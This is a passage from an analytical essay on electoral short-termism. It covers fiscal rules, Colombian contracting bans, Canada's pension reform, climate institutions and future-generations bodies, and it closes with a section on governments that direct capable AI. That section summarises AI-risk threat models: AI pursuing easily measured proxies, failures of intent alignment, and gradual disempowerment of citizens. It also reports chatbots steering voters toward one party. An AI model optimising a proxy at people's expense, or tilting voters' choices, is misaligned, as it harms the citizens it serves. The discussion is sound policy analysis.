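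A smaller election cycle does not make the rule good for long-term investment. Day-to-day spending did not rise before elections in either group of towns, so the rule worked by holding back construction. Municipal investment in most of Italy fell from about €600 per person in 2005 to €400 in 2012, though the economic crisis probably contributed. Bonfatti and Forni regard a smaller election cycle as an improvement in itself, but I think that depends on what the towns gave up. Cancelling an unneeded sports hall does no harm, but some towns may repair a flood wall only because an election is coming, and the rule could prevent that repair. Rogoff's warning also applies, since competent mayors may be harder to recognise if a rule stops them from showing what they can do.

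### Getting round a fiscal rule

According to *To what extent do fiscal spending rules affect budget composition*, the economist James Poterba thought in 1996 that the evidence favoured the view that budget rules constrain governments over the view that governments can always get round them. The Italian results support him, but governments also have several ways to comply with a limit only on paper.

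Governments can move spending off the books. Some Italian municipalities passed investment to companies they owned, sometimes to escape the pact. Bonfatti and Forni had almost no information on these companies. They studied smaller towns partly because these shifted less investment this way, so the rule may have been less effective in big cities than their estimates suggest.

A government can also get around a spending ceiling by cutting taxes, which may please voters just as much and widen the deficit by the same amount. A deficit limit covers both spending and tax cuts, but it gives the government a reason to exaggerate how much revenue it will collect.

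Suppose a country has a GDP of €1,000 billion and collects 40 per cent of it in taxes. If the finance ministry overstates next year's growth by one percentage point, it will expect about €4 billion too much revenue. The government can then plan €4 billion of extra spending and still report the same deficit. The shortfall appears in the accounts later, perhaps after the election.

In a 2011 study, Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments were too optimistic on average, especially those in the euro area, which had to meet the European limit on deficits. A rule that relies on governments' own forecasts may therefore encourage them to be too optimistic. Frankel did not find the same optimism in Chile, where the government takes key assumptions from panels of outside experts.

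Rules can sometimes improve information too. Mayors who want to look active may promise more investment than they intend to deliver. When total spending is fixed, a new road visibly means giving up something else. Anna Laura Mancini and Pietro Tommasino compared the plans and final accounts of about 8,000 Italian municipalities. SIEP's *Fiscal rules and the reliability of public investment plans* reports that their evidence supports the idea that limits on actual spending make mayors' promises more realistic.

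### Brazil's fiscal council

A fiscal council is an independent public body that checks budget forecasts and estimates the cost of policies. Its work makes it harder for a government to hide the cost of a promise until after the election. Brazil's council, the Independent Fiscal Institution, belongs to the Senate and can publish its estimates, but it cannot block a law.

It did publish them in 2026, counting 298.4 billion reais of benefits and other policies in the year of Lula's re-election campaign (Tribuna do Paraná, 2026). A newspaper counted 46 measures totaling 354 billion reais. Brazilians could find out roughly how much the government was offering, but the measures still went ahead and Lula won.

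A large total can also be hard to interpret. One programme aimed to renegotiate up to 150 billion reais of private debts, but its estimated cost to the public was at most 15 billion through 2028. The finance ministry replied that the totals did not all represent extra costs for the 2027 budget, and promised adjustments to meet the country's fiscal targets. The totals do mix different things. However, the adjustments would come after the election, so voters could judge the benefits but could not yet check whether the government would make the savings.

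Many of the measures were tax cuts, loans or debt relief rather than ordinary spending. Besides cutting fuel taxes, the government abolished a 20 per cent tax on small foreign purchases and expanded a programme of vehicle loans for drivers. In October it approved a plan to forgive tax debts of very small businesses from January 2027. A government trying to get round a spending limit would probably choose such measures, but they would also appeal to one that simply wanted to be popular.

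### Colombia's ban on direct contracts

Since 2005, Colombian law has banned most no-bid public contracts from four months before a presidential election until the runoff. At other times, public bodies can award these contracts to hire professionals or deal with a sole supplier, for example, and politicians can use them to reward supporters. In 2026 the ban lasted from 31 January to 21 June. It exempts health, defence, emergencies and some other cases, and public bodies can still buy through competitive procedures.

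Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, counted the contracts that public bodies signed each week between 2012 and 2026, excluding 2020. They compared weeks in the four presidential election years with the same weeks in the ten other years. To allow for general growth in contracting, they measured each year's contracts against that year's level several months before the ban would start.

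| Period | Direct contracts | Small purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last two weeks before the ban | +209% (p = 0.001) | +18% (p = 0.232) |
| During the ban | −95% (p = 0.001) | +18% (p = 0.005) |
| Ten weeks after the runoff | +6% (p = 0.872) | −9% (p = 0.126) |
| Whole period, from eight weeks before the ban | −26% (p = 0.177) | +6% (p = 0.239) |

Four election years are too few for the usual tests of significance, so the researchers treated every possible set of four years out of 14 as if they were the election years. None of the other 1,000 sets produced a fall as extreme as the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For the whole period, nearly 18 per cent of the sets gave a difference at least as large as the real 26 per cent fall, so the researchers cannot distinguish that fall from zero.

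The 95 per cent fall in direct contracts during the ban mostly shows that officials obeyed the law, but they also adapted to it by signing more contracts beforehand. In all four election cycles, direct contracts ran at about three times their usual level in the last two weeks before the ban. If contracts were normally spread evenly across weeks, this rush would add about four weeks' worth, while a 20-week ban would remove about 19. The rush could replace more than four weeks' worth, though, because it comes in late January, when public bodies may be signing many of their contracts for the year.

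The figures also show the number of contracts rather than the amount spent. An official who signs one ten-month contract in January instead of two five-month ones halves the count without spending any less. The ban may have prevented some contracts, or may only have changed when officials signed them and how long they lasted.

Some buying moved to other procedures. Small purchases, which use a quick form of competition open only to contracts below a set value, rose by 18 per cent during the ban. They cannot have replaced much of the lost business, because competitive procedures of all kinds made up only about 6 per cent of the records on the newer of Colombia's two procurement platforms. But small purchases are open to manipulation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that officials often set a contract's estimated value just below the limit. They estimate that 86 per cent of the purchases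 within 5 per cent below the limit would not have been there without it. These contracts went unusually often to suppliers the public body already used. During the ban, even more purchases clustered just below the limit.

Politicians can also change the ban. A milder restriction stops local governments from signing certain agreements with other public bodies before any election. Congress lifted it for the 2022 elections through a budget law passed in 2021. The Constitutional Court retroactively struck down that change in May 2022, after it had been in use for months. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño detected no effect from either the milder restriction or its suspension.

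*Discretion at the Margin* is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors declares that he is a partner in firms that advise Colombian public bodies. An earlier study by Andrés Cañón Spell and colleagues found that the ban had no effect. The new paper attributes that finding to their use of month-to-month changes. If contracting falls from 100 to 5 and stays there for four months, the monthly changes are −95, 0, 0 and 0. A regression that tests for a fall in every month of the ban could easily miss that drop. This explanation is convincing for the drop during the ban, but it does not settle whether the ban reduced contracting overall.

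The ban also does not affect much of the known election cycle. Drazen and Eslava found that Colombian mayors built more roads before local elections, when the presidential ban does not apply. During a presidential campaign, a public body can still commission a road through an open tender.

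## Commitments and bodies meant to protect the long term

A rule can stop a government from spending before an election, but it cannot make one invest in long-term projects such as flood walls. Elected governments do sometimes ask voters to pay now for benefits decades later. In February 1997, less than four months before a general election, Canada's finance minister proposed raising pension contributions by almost 70 per cent over six years, so that later workers would not have to pay far more. His party won the election, and Parliament passed the increase that December.

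To explain such decisions, *Governing for the long term* (Jacobs, 2011) compares pension reforms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. *Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) summarises the three conditions that Jacobs found. Politicians need to be safe enough electorally to survive voters' anger about the cost. They also need to agree that the investment will pay off and that later politicians are unlikely to misuse it. The organised groups that bear the cost, such as employers and unions, must prefer the investment to their alternatives. Whether they do depends on how a country's institutions distribute power.

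### Why powerful groups agree to pay

Employers' federations and unions look further ahead than most voters, because they have staff who study what a policy will cost their members in twenty years. They would still rather have somebody else pay. Suppose a pension shortfall will cost 100 in thirty years and spending 30 now would prevent it, with both sums in today's money. If employers' allies control the government, employers can get future pensions cut by 100 and pay nothing themselves, so they have no reason to pay 15, half the cost of prevention.

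If the unions' allies can block those cuts, employers and unions might each expect to lose 50 by doing nothing, so both would gain by paying 15 now. On this argument, the power to block can make long-term investment more likely, because it stops each group from passing the problem to another. Political scientists usually expect painful reforms to fail where many groups can block them.

Jacobs (2008) tested the idea on Britain and the United States in *The Politics of When*. In the mid-1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government proposed replacing Britain's earnings-related state pension with compulsory private saving. For a time, the country would have had to pay for both the new savings and the state pensions that people had already earned. Firms with their own pension schemes would immediately have paid 3 percentage points more in payroll tax. In return, the plan would have saved £26 billion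 a year by 2033.

British employers objected to the reform even though they had a lot to gain from it. Without it, the contributions they shared with workers would rise from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033. But Thatcher had a huge majority and could simply cut future pensions, which would save employers the money at no cost to them. The cabinet did roughly that in 1986, when it made private saving voluntary and cut future spending on earnings-related pensions by about half, with most of the cuts long delayed. The investment wasn't made, even though Thatcher wanted it and was electorally safe.

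In 1977, US Social Security was close to running out of money. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts. President Jimmy Carter and Democratic leaders wanted to draw on general taxes, which fall more heavily on business and the wealthy. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, which left only a quick rise in the payroll tax. It was the largest peacetime tax increase the country had seen, at more than 0.4 per cent of national output a year in the first four years. Much the same happened in 1983 under a Republican president, though that package also raised the retirement age.

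Jacobs titles his chapter on Germany's reforms of 1989 and 2001 "Constrained by uncertainty", which points to the condition about expected returns. Politicians, like voters, can doubt that promised benefits will arrive. A pension fund that takes decades to build is a poor investment if a later government is likely to spend it.

The comparison is good evidence about organised groups, because Jacobs documents what each side first wanted and what it settled for. It is weaker evidence about electoral safety, because he chose reforms in which politicians already had some protection from voters. The cases therefore cannot show how often governments without that protection would have invested. The protection was a divided opposition in Britain and a crisis in the United States that made tax rises easier to justify. With a definition that broad, a researcher could probably find some protection behind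 any costly reform that succeeded.

### How Canada raised its pension contributions

Canada is a useful check on the American cases because it acted without an immediate crisis. The Canada Pension Plan pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits from contributions split equally between workers and employers. In February 1995 the plan's actuaries reported that its fund would be empty by 2015 and that contributions would then have to exceed 14 per cent of covered earnings, according to a speech in the House of Commons recorded by openparliament.ca (1997). At the time of the report, the fund still held enough to pay benefits for about two years.

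In 1996 the federal and provincial governments published a paper on the problem and held consultations in every province. Changing the plan required the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, with two-thirds of the population. In practice Ontario and Quebec each had a veto. Ontario's Conservative government was close to business and wanted lower benefits and a 10 per cent ceiling on contributions. Quebec's governing party, which had ties to the unions, rejected most of the benefit cuts and wanted to raise contributions over time.

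The talks continued through the year. In December, Department of Finance Canada's *1997 Canada Pension Plan Contribution Rate Confirmed* (1996) announced that governments had still not agreed and that the contribution rate would rise automatically to 5.85 per cent under a 1991 schedule. A government therefore could not freeze the rate by refusing to compromise.

The agreement of February 1997 set a final contribution rate of 9.9 per cent, just under Ontario's ceiling. The rate would rise much faster than planned and then stay at that level.

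| Contribution rate, per cent of covered earnings | 1997 | 2003 | 2016 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reform | 5.85 | 7.35 | 10.1 | 14.2 (projected) |
| With reform | 6.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The plan would also cut the cost of benefits by about 9 per cent by 2030, mainly through less generous formulas for future claimants. Department of Finance Canada's *Draft Legislation to Amend the Canada Pension Plan Tabled* (1997) stated that the changes would not affect retired pensioners or anyone over 65 at the end of the year. The exemption spared the people most likely to notice a cut before they voted. Eight provinces supported the package, and the two that did not, British Columbia and Saskatchewan, were too few to stop it.

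The bill then died when the government called an election in April. The governing Liberals won against a right-wing opposition split between two parties. The government brought the bill back in September with stricter rules on conflicts of interest, and it became law on 18 December.

Wrobel and Domingue (1997), in *Bill C-2*, calculated that the contributions of a self-employed person at the top of the scale would rise from about $1,890 a year to about $3,270 in 2003. Critics called the increase a "job killer". Others said that young workers would get less from the plan than from saving privately, and that current pensioners should bear some of the cost. This last complaint has some merit, because the reform protected workers of the 2020s and later at the expense of workers in the late 1990s, while people who had already retired after years of low contributions lost nothing.

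Governments also had to protect the growing fund from themselves. Until then, the plan had lent its spare money to the provinces at the federal government's borrowing rate. The new law created a 12-director investment board and barred legislators and government employees from serving on it. The board had to seek the highest return it could without undue risk, and provinces that wanted to borrow had to pay market rates.

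### Whether later governments kept the bargain

Canada kept the 9.9 per cent rate from 2003 until 2026. The fund grew from about $39 billion in 1996 to $651 billion at the end of 2024, according to OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* (2026), from the office of the country's chief actuary. These figures leave out a separate tier of benefits that Canada added in 2019. Advisor.ca's *CPP Investments earned 7.8% for fiscal 2026, net assets total $793.3 billion* (2026) gives the investment board's total. The outcome changed, since workers paid more than the old schedule required and the money is in the fund.

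It is harder to credit the fund with averting the disaster. The chief actuary now projects that if Canada paid for each year's benefits out of that year's contributions, it would need a contribution rate of about 9.85 per cent in 2030. The 1995 forecast for 2030 was 14.2 per cent. Benefit cuts explain some of the difference, as does a freeze on the amount of earnings exempt from contributions, which means that workers now pay on more of their income. But these changes probably don't explain all of it, so part of the improvement must come from an economy and population that turned out better than the actuaries had feared.

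Most of the return on the fund is therefore still to come. On the same projections, benefits will cost 11 per cent of covered earnings in 2050 and 13.9 per cent in 2100, but investment income will let contributors pay much less. In 2025 contributions still exceeded the year's benefits, and the chief actuary expects the plan to start using investment income to pay benefits in 2027, three decades after the reform passed.

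In 2026 governments decided to cut the contribution rate to 9.5 per cent from January 2027. The federal economic update cited "affordability pressures", and Daily Hive's *Canadian paycheques to increase as feds cut contribution rate for major benefit* (2026) reports that finance ministers agreed unanimously. An employee earning $70,000 will save about $133 a year, according to the Government of Canada's *Legislation passes to implement measures from the Spring Economic Update 2026* (2026).

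The cut will leave the fund 8 per cent smaller in 2050 than it would have been, and 30 per cent smaller in 2100. The chief actuary still considers the plan sustainable, because the lowest rate that would support it is about 9.2 per cent. But the margin above that minimum shrinks from roughly 0.7 percentage points to 0.3, so a run of poor investment returns would force a rate increase sooner.

Governments are tempted by a large surplus even when independent managers look after it. Still, this looks more like a refund than a government taking the money for its own use. Canada had held its last federal election a year earlier, so the timing does not suggest a pre-election gift. The law also required the chief actuary to report on the bill's effects, much as a fiscal council would, and she published her figures before the bill passed.

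The American bargain has held up less well. The 1977 reform was supposed to last for about fifty years, but a weak economy brought Social Security back to the edge of insolvency by 1982. Projections made in 1983 showed the system staying solvent until 2060, but in 2025 its trustees expected the retirement fund to run out in 2033. Jacobs also raises, but does not settle, the objection that Social Security's surpluses made it easier for Congress to borrow for other purposes. If that is right, Americans paid higher payroll taxes without the country as a whole saving much more.

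### Climate policy and proportional representation

With pensions, governments can choose who will bear a future loss, but they cannot reserve a stable climate for their supporters. The conflict over climate policy is therefore mostly about who pays today. Finnegan (2022), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, asked why some rich democracies impose much higher costs than others, although all had accepted similar emissions targets by 1992.

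His answer combines two institutions. One is proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in line with their votes. A party that loses 2 per cent of the vote loses about 2 per cent of the seats. Under British or American rules, it might lose dozens of close districts. Proportional systems also tend to produce coalitions, and voters find it harder to blame one party for a fuel tax when four parties passed it. Both effects make it safer for politicians to raise consumer prices.

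The other institution is concertation, in which the government regularly bargains with national federations of employers and unions before a law reaches parliament. Industry gets exemptions or refunds in exchange for not campaigning against the policy. All the main parties usually accept the deal, so a new government is less likely to repeal it. Finnegan expects that without such bargaining, governments will impose costs on industry, industry will fight the policy in public, and industry's political allies will reverse it when they next win an election.

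In the 2019 working-paper version, Finnegan measured policy with estimates of the "shadow price" of carbon-based energy in 33 sectors of each economy from 1995 to 2009. The measure is

$$\lambda_E = Z_E - p_E$$

where $Z_E$ is what a unit of energy effectively costs a user once taxes, subsidies and regulations count, and $p_E$ is its undistorted world price. If a fuel costs €50 on the world market and policy raises its effective cost to €80, $\lambda_E$ is €30. A subsidy that lowered the cost to €40 would make it −€10. Finnegan averaged the figure across sectors to get a country's overall stringency, and he compared service sectors with industrial ones to see whether consumers or producers paid more. (The service estimates use household energy prices.)

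Policy was stricter where electoral rules were more proportional and concertation was stronger, and strictest where a country had both. Those countries also charged consumers much more than producers. A country can give industry exemptions and still have a stricter policy overall. Suppose one country adds €60 to the price for households and €20 for industry, while another adds €25 for each. If both groups count equally, the first country's average is €40 and the second's is €25, even though industry pays less in the first country.

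Matto Mildenberger, another political scientist, argues that this kind of bargaining gives carbon-intensive industries a permanent say in climate policy, which they use to keep it weak. He and Finnegan disagree partly about whose costs to count. Mildenberger's argument concerns costs for producers, while Finnegan also includes costs for consumers. Finnegan expects industry's costs to rise gradually once a deal exists, but his data stop in 2009, when many climate policies were still new.

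The measure includes every policy that changes energy prices, so even a petrol tax that a finance ministry introduced to raise revenue counts as an investment in the climate. The results are also correlations. Countries rarely change their electoral systems, and those with proportional representation tend to have concertation too, so it is hard to separate the effect of either one from the effects of other things Sweden and Denmark have in common. Campos, Ginefra and colleagues distinguish such evidence from quasi-experiments in their review, *Institutions and Climate Change*.

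If Finnegan is right, these governments are far-sighted partly because voters cannot easily punish them. That would protect bad policies just as well. Thatcher's government was electorally safe too, and it ended up using that safety to put the costs on future pensioners.

### Officials who speak for future people

A more direct approach is to appoint somebody to represent people who cannot vote yet. Finland, Israel, Hungary and Wales have all tried it.

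| Body | Main powers | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Replies to a government report on the future each term | Parliament made it permanent in 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, from 2001 | Could demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Parliament appointed nobody after the first term ended in 2006, and abolished it in 2010 |
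| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, from 2008 | Could investigate complaints, challenge permits and join court cases | Became a deputy in a general ombudsman's office in 2012 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, which they must answer | A second commissioner took office in 2023 |

Politicians abolished or weakened only the two bodies that could most easily hold up a decision. In Israel, members of parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. Hungary's case is less clear, because Viktor Orbán's government merged several ombudsmen at once under its new constitution and did not single this one out. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a body needs the power to obstruct today's politicians in order to protect future people, and that those politicians can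 usually take that power away.

The best-known decision that a future generations commissioner may have changed was in Wales. The Welsh government planned a motorway around Newport at a cost of more than £1 billion, and the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited the cost and said that he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. Drakeford might have rejected the road without Howe's opposition, since it was expensive, many other people opposed it, and he had only recently replaced a first minister who was more sympathetic to it.

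The wording of a constitution can sometimes protect future generations more than an office does. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The court relied on the state's constitutional duty to preserve water for future generations. The country's president, not the ombudsman, had brought the case.

Finland's committee has lasted longest, perhaps because it threatens nobody. Its members are sitting politicians from government and opposition parties, and it rarely handles bills. It does ensure that each government writes a report about the future and that parliament discusses it. These reports and discussions are evidence of attention to the future, but showing more would require a budget or law that changed as a result. *(How) do climate institutions matter?* identifies the same gap in research on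 climate laws and advisory councils. According to the paper, researchers either correlate such institutions with outcomes or study one type closely, and neither method lets them systematically trace how a body affects policymaking.

International commitments are weaker still. In September 2024 the United Nations adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, asking governments to take later generations into account. That December the European Union made one of its commissioners, Glenn Micallef, responsible for "intergenerational fairness", along with youth, culture and sport. His task was to prepare a strategy, and national governments still decide most spending on pensions, schools and flood defences.

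### Asking people to imagine the future

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues use an approach called Future Design, which asks some of the people in a meeting to speak as if they belonged to a later generation. In 2017 Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and others reported a laboratory test in which small groups chose between a larger payment that reduced what later groups could earn and a smaller one that left later groups no worse off. Participants chose the smaller payment 28 per cent of the time in ordinary groups and 60 per cent of the time when one member was assigned to negotiate for future generations.

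That is a large effect for such a simple change, and the representative had no power to block a decision. But a long-term policy has to survive many decisions in a row. If five successive groups each chose independently at those rates, the chance that all five would choose sustainably would be about 8 per cent with a representative of the future and 0.2 per cent without one. The representative would greatly improve the odds, but the policy would still usually fail. Canada's pension fund did better partly because its rules did not require each new government to make the whole choice again.

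Government also differs from the laboratory in ways that probably shrink the effect. The participants divided modest sums, no employers' federation lobbied them, and they did not have to explain the smaller payment to voters. Some may also have chosen the sustainable option because the role made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see.

The Japanese town of Yahaba has used the method outside the laboratory. In planning workshops there, residents who spoke as people living in 2060 set different priorities from those who spoke for the present, and they were more willing to take on difficult long-term problems. But the workshops produced proposals, and a council may not fund a proposal even if it praises it. A better test would randomly choose which of the towns that wanted to try the method got to use it, then compare how many old water mains the two groups had replaced ten years later.

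## Governments that direct capable AI

Capable AI could take over much of the work that government officials now do, from drafting laws to running services. A system that does exactly what its government wants will also serve whatever aims elections have encouraged. If Ada wants the streets finished before an October vote and tells an AI system to arrange it, an obedient system will finish the streets and leave the water mains for later. This problem differs from many fears about AI in government, which concern systems that pursue aims nobody gave them.

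Only part of this argument rests on observation. Researchers have found officials in Russia, Colombia and the United States changing what they do as a vote approaches, but nobody has yet observed a government that hands most of its work to AI. The argument depends on the assumptions that such a government would still have to win elections and that its AI would follow instructions faithfully. If so, electoral pressure on the government's aims should reach everything the AI does, though it could become stronger or weaker on the way.

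### Obedient AI and easily measured goals

In the best-known argument of this kind, *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because nobody can score the attempts quickly enough to learn from them. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. For example, a police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a legislature might pass laws that only seem to solve problems.

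Christiano was describing what could happen if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want. He thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. The argument from elections applies even if they succeed completely. Ada would still ask for streets even if her system could plan brilliantly for the next century.

Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, came closer to the electoral version, arguing that governments will use AI for short-term objectives because they want to be re-elected, and that a government that holds back may lose office to one that doesn't. Clarke's example is a police chief who knows that a crime-prediction system is biased but keeps using it, because without it reported crime would probably rise and damage his career. Clarke also assumed that intent alignment had failed.

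Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, questioned this example in a comment on Clarke's post, arguing that a far-sighted chief might also prefer a biased algorithm to biased people if it led to less crime and lower costs. The same caution applies to governments, since an AI system that fills potholes quickly is useful even if the mayor wants it only to win votes.

Carl Shulman doubted that the world Christiano described would last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage. This reply is weaker against the electoral argument, because obedient AI can repair the neglected water mains only if the people who direct it have a reason to ask for repairs.

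### How AI could strengthen the pressure

Faster work could make Ada's priorities more lopsided. With ten months of staff time, she gave eight to the streets and two to the mains because of the votes, when the town would have done best with five each. Suppose AI makes street work ten times as productive and does nothing for the mains. On the same assumptions, Ada would now give the mains about one week. The town would do best if she gave them about four weeks, which is also less than before because each month of street work now achieves so much more.

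If AI made both jobs ten times as productive, however, Ada would have the equivalent of 100 months of work. She would still give the streets four times as much as the mains, but the mains would get the equivalent of 20 months, four times what the town would ideally have given them before. Distorted priorities do less harm when much more work can be done. They do more harm if Christiano is right that AI improves measurable work much faster than other work.

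AI could also make it cheaper to buy votes with public money. Much of the disaster relief that Healy and Malhotra studied presumably went to people whose votes it didn't change. Suppose a government gives $100 to each of 10,000 households and wins 50 votes, at $20,000 per vote. If an AI system could identify 1,000 households that contain 40 of those 50 voters, and the government paid only those households, each vote would cost $2,500. Voters' dislike of borrowing may discourage such giveaways now, but it would discourage them less if a government could win most of the same votes with a tenth of the money.

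AI might also make it easier for governments to hide costs, which in Shi and Svensson's model would mean more borrowing before elections. A finance ministry could use AI to search tax law and accounting rules for promises that cost little this year and a great deal after the vote. Officials already look for such promises, but they only have time to examine a limited number of options.

All three effects are inferences from how governments behave without AI. Better tools for opponents, journalists and auditors could cancel some of them.

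### Forecasts, watchdogs and shorter waits

A voter with an AI assistant could ask for total economic growth over a president's term and get the figure in seconds. Being given this figure corrected people's judgements in Healy and Lenz's experiments. It is unclear whether many voters would ask for it, and early evidence suggests that assistants may steer them towards something else.

In the last week before Japan's general election of February 2026, researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party voters with various policy positions should support. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that the answers depended mainly on voters' policy positions, and that the models overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party. The researchers traced this to the sources the models could reach. Such advice matches voters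 with parties' promises and does little to check an incumbent's record. A party might also be able to influence it by making its own material easier to find.

Better forecasts could also help governments, if leaders want to hear them. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. A case involving South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, shows how that might look. The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that he invited officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting, which critics said could undermine their independence. Lee replied on social media that he had checked with Google's Gemini, using AI to defend his decision rather than to test it.

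AI might do more good by showing voters what a policy achieved. If, the morning after a storm, a model could estimate how much water a levee had kept out of each street, voters would see the benefit of prevention almost as clearly as that of a relief cheque. But the opposition would publish its own estimate, and voters would have to decide which to believe.

In one small case, AI has already helped a watchdog. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports that a member of the public in Estonia built an AI tool to look for mistakes in legislation. The tool flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the government about €2 million a month. The prime minister then suggested that parliament check its bills with AI. A government could also use AI to find such gaps and exploit them, so the benefit depends on who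 searches first and who publishes the result.

AI could also weaken the pressure for short-term results by delivering some distant benefits sooner, such as a new vaccine or a better power station design. A shorter wait would give later governments less time to divert the money, and the government that paid for the benefit might still be in office to take the credit. But AI will not shorten the wait for benefits that depend on children growing up, or for a pension promised for 2060.

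### Re-election odds of 0.8 and 0.5

AI could also change which politicians hold office. When short-term politicians like Ben won re-election with probability 0.6 and far-sighted ones like Ada with probability 0.5, the short-term politicians held 56 per cent of seats. Suppose AI lets Ben deliver so many visible results that his probability rises to 0.8, while Ada's stays at 0.5 because the results of her work still come too late to help her. Short-term politicians would then serve five terms on average and far-sighted ones two. If equal numbers of each enter politics, short-term politicians would hold 5/7 of the seats, or about 71 per cent.

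Most of the change would come quickly. Starting from 56 per cent, the short-term share would reach 61 per cent after one election and 67 per cent after three. If newcomers copied the people already in office, the share would keep rising towards 100 per cent. Starting from an even split, it would pass 90 per cent after seven elections instead of 22.

The outcome depends on which politicians AI helps.

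| Effect of AI | Ben's re-election odds | Ada's re-election odds | Short-term share in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Ben delivers more visible results | 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Both kinds gain equally | 0.9 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Voters can see Ada's long-term work | 0.6 | 0.7 | 43% |

Ben benefits even when AI helps both kinds of incumbent equally. If their chances of re-election are 0.9 and 0.8, his advantage is still ten points, but he now loses half as often as Ada, so he lasts twice as long on average. Anything that makes incumbents harder to remove will increase the effect of a small advantage that some of them already have.

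These odds are invented, and researchers have not yet shown that short-term politicians have any such advantage, with or without AI. Voters also seem to select for competence, and if AI made competence easier to see, that effect could grow too.

### If states stop needing their citizens

The argument so far assumes that governments using AI will still care about winning votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that elections are the visible reason states stay attentive to their citizens, but that states also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. That need has given even autocrats a reason to provide schools, because a modern economy requires educated workers.

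If AI came to do most of this work, a government would lose less by ignoring its people. Its revenue would come mainly from taxes on AI profits. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and surveillance could stop protests before they grew. People might still vote, but politicians would have less need to give them anything. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

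A government that no longer feared voters would have no reason to finish Ada's streets by October. It would also have little reason to replace the mains, unless someone with power over it wanted them replaced. The careers of China's city leaders suggest that superiors, like voters, prefer visible work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a version of the first argument when it says that AI may follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The two effects could occur in sequence, since AI can help a minister design a popular tax cut long before it replaces the tax revenue from the people who receive it. But the two arguments lead to different predictions about budgets. If governments use AI to respond to electoral pressure, those that adopt it should get better at pleasing voters before elections. If governments' dependence on citizens matters more, pre-election spending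 should shrink as AI provides more of the revenue.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it has exceptions. Norway earns a lot from oil, yet it remains a responsive democracy and saves much of the money for later generations, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil. De Haan and colleagues' results also suggest that rulers who cannot lose still spend more before elections, so some of that spending might continue even if governments no longer feared defeat.

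*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, overstates the comparison when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. It argues that governments should pass such a tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The timing is sensible, but the money would still come from AI and not from citizens' work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such revenue to make governments less responsive.

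*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters may not allow this. In November 2026, many Americans voted to interrupt at least the construction.

### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

AI runs in data centres, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* reports that Democrats took the governor's office from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who promised to pause or restrict data centres. Campaigns across the country spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation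 or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

It is harder to say how many votes the issue moved. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, the lowest share for any of the five issues in the poll. Corruption scored 90 per cent and the cost of living 89, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reported. Mint puts the Republican defeat down mainly to living costs and the Iran war. Economic growth had sped up before the vote, but prices had risen faster than pay for six months.

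Local ballot measures are better evidence of what people thought about data centres, because voters were deciding only that issue. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 44 restrictions passed out of 47 proposed, with 77 per cent of the votes in favour. They published this count in a campaigning outlet before all the votes were in, and Broadband Breakfast put the number of measures at 41. In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent voted to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. But local measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong, so these majorities are probably larger than the national one.

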